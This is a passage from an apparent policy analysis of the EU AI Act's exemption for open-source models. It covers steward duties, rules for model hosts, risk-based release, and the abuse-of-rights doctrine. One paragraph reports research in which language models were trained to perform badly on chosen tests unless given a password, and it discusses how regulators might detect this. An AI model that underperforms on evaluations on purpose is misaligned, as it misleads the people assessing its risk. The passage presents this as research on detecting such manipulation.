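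An "open-source software steward" falls between the programmer and the manufacturer. It is an organisation that gives lasting support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. The foundations behind widely used programs are typical examples. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. Authorities cannot fine it for failing to meet these duties. Most of the regulation does not apply until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how well these rules work.

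inno3 sees an echo of the commercial-activity test in the AI Act's condition on monetisation. But software that fails to count as commercial escapes the whole Cyber Resilience Act, while an open-source model escapes only three duties.

DeepSeek and Ai2 probably both qualify for the present exemption, but a commercial-activity test would treat them differently. DeepSeek gives away R1's weights and earns money from its API, so it would probably count as a manufacturer and have to write full documentation. Ai2, a non-profit, might count as a steward or have no duties. The change would put the paperwork on the organisation better able to pay for it, but companies would lose a reward for publishing their weights under free terms.

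A steward rule for AI could instead add a few light duties to the exemption. The publisher of an exempt model might have to:

- name a contact for the AI Office and for businesses that use the model;
- have a written procedure for handling reports of faults;
- warn users when it learns of a serious fault;
- keep the public description of the model up to date.

None of this requires control over released copies, and a named contact would partly make up for the missing EU representative.

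Sites that host other people's models would need separate rules. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. A rule for model hosts would have to go further, for example by requiring them to ask each uploader for a licence, the provider's name and the model the upload is based on. A host that kept downloaders' contact details could also pass warnings on to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose an automated check to show uploaders whether they need to report on compliance and what is missing. With millions of repositories, even a good check would bother many people who have no duties. Hosts also cannot easily verify how much computing power somebody used.

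Hugging Face could introduce such a check voluntarily. The Commission could encourage it in guidelines and clarify when a foundation that supports a model counts as its provider. But guidelines cannot create duties for stewards or hosts. That would require amending the Act to add new definitions and change Article 53(2).

### Duties that depend on risk

Özcan and colleagues propose that the way a developer releases a model should depend on how safe the developer can show it to be. Most models could still be open to everyone. A model above an agreed danger threshold, but with clear scientific value, would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

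They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. This would be hard. In their own example, reports on biological misuse from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself, but differed on how urgent the danger was. The National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and RAND on general language models. So a model's grade could depend on which specialists the institute asked and what they tested.

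A safety grade, like the certification of crypto protocols, does not depend on who controls the product. It also does not determine which paperwork the developer must provide, because the proposal is about whether and how to release the weights.

The Commission could make the exemption depend more on risk without amending Article 53(2), by using its power to designate dangerous models below the compute threshold. It can also change the thresholds under Article 51 through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Guidelines could explain in advance what would lead to a designation, such as a certain result on hacking tests. A duty to pass a safety test before publishing any open model, however small, would need new legislation.

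A developer that gave only verified researchers access to a model's weights would lose the exemption, because the weights would no longer be public. This seems acceptable, since documentation is worth having for any model dangerous enough to restrict.

Developers could try to manipulate a risk test too. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to do badly on chosen tests unless given a password. This is easier to detect in an open-weight model than in one available only through an API, because the AI Office can download the model and try to recover the hidden skill through further training. Even so, a risk test would not help the hospital if R1 turned out to be safe but poorly documented.

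### Artificial compliance and abuse of rights

Yew and colleagues describe three ways a company might get around the AI Act. It can try to stay outside the Act, for instance by having a person outside the EU read a model's output and send only their own decision to EU customers. It can claim an exemption, perhaps by calling product development "research" until launch. Or it can aim for a category with lighter duties, by spreading training over so many machines that nobody can measure the computing power.

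These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little evidence that companies do such things under the Act, so they rely on parallels from other fields, such as a car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. They also cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models. That is not the cost of producing the documents that Article 53(2) waives, so the temptation to fake openness is presumably weaker than the figure suggests.

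EU law has a general remedy for artificial compliance, the doctrine of *abuse of rights*. The leading case is *Emsland-Stärke*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2000. A German company had formally met the conditions for a subsidy on exports to countries outside the Community by exporting starch products to Switzerland. It collected the subsidy, but the goods then went straight back, unchanged and by the same means of transport.

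The Court held that abuse requires two elements. A person must have formally met a rule's conditions without fulfilling the rule's purpose, and must have created those conditions artificially to gain the advantage. The Court left the national court to decide whether both elements were present. It has since applied the doctrine in other fields, including value added tax.

Suppose a company sells API access to a compact model. It also publishes the same model under an Apache licence, but pads it with billions of useless parameters so that almost nobody can load it. The licence has no defects and the weights are public, but outsiders can't study the model or build on it. Because the padding has no technical use, it would be good evidence that the company wanted only the exemption. Kimi K3 is also too large for most people to run, but Moonshot made it that large to make it more capable.

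Withholding training data would not be abuse, because Article 53(2) allows it. The Commission therefore couldn't use the doctrine to impose a stricter definition of openness. The doctrine would also rarely apply, because companies usually have other reasons to publish weights, such as reputation or recruitment, and the AI Office would struggle to prove that the exemption was the real aim.

If abuse were found, the company would lose the exemption and have to write the missing documentation. Fining it for the earlier period would be harder. In *Emsland-Stärke*, the Court held that repaying a subsidy is not a penalty, and that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.
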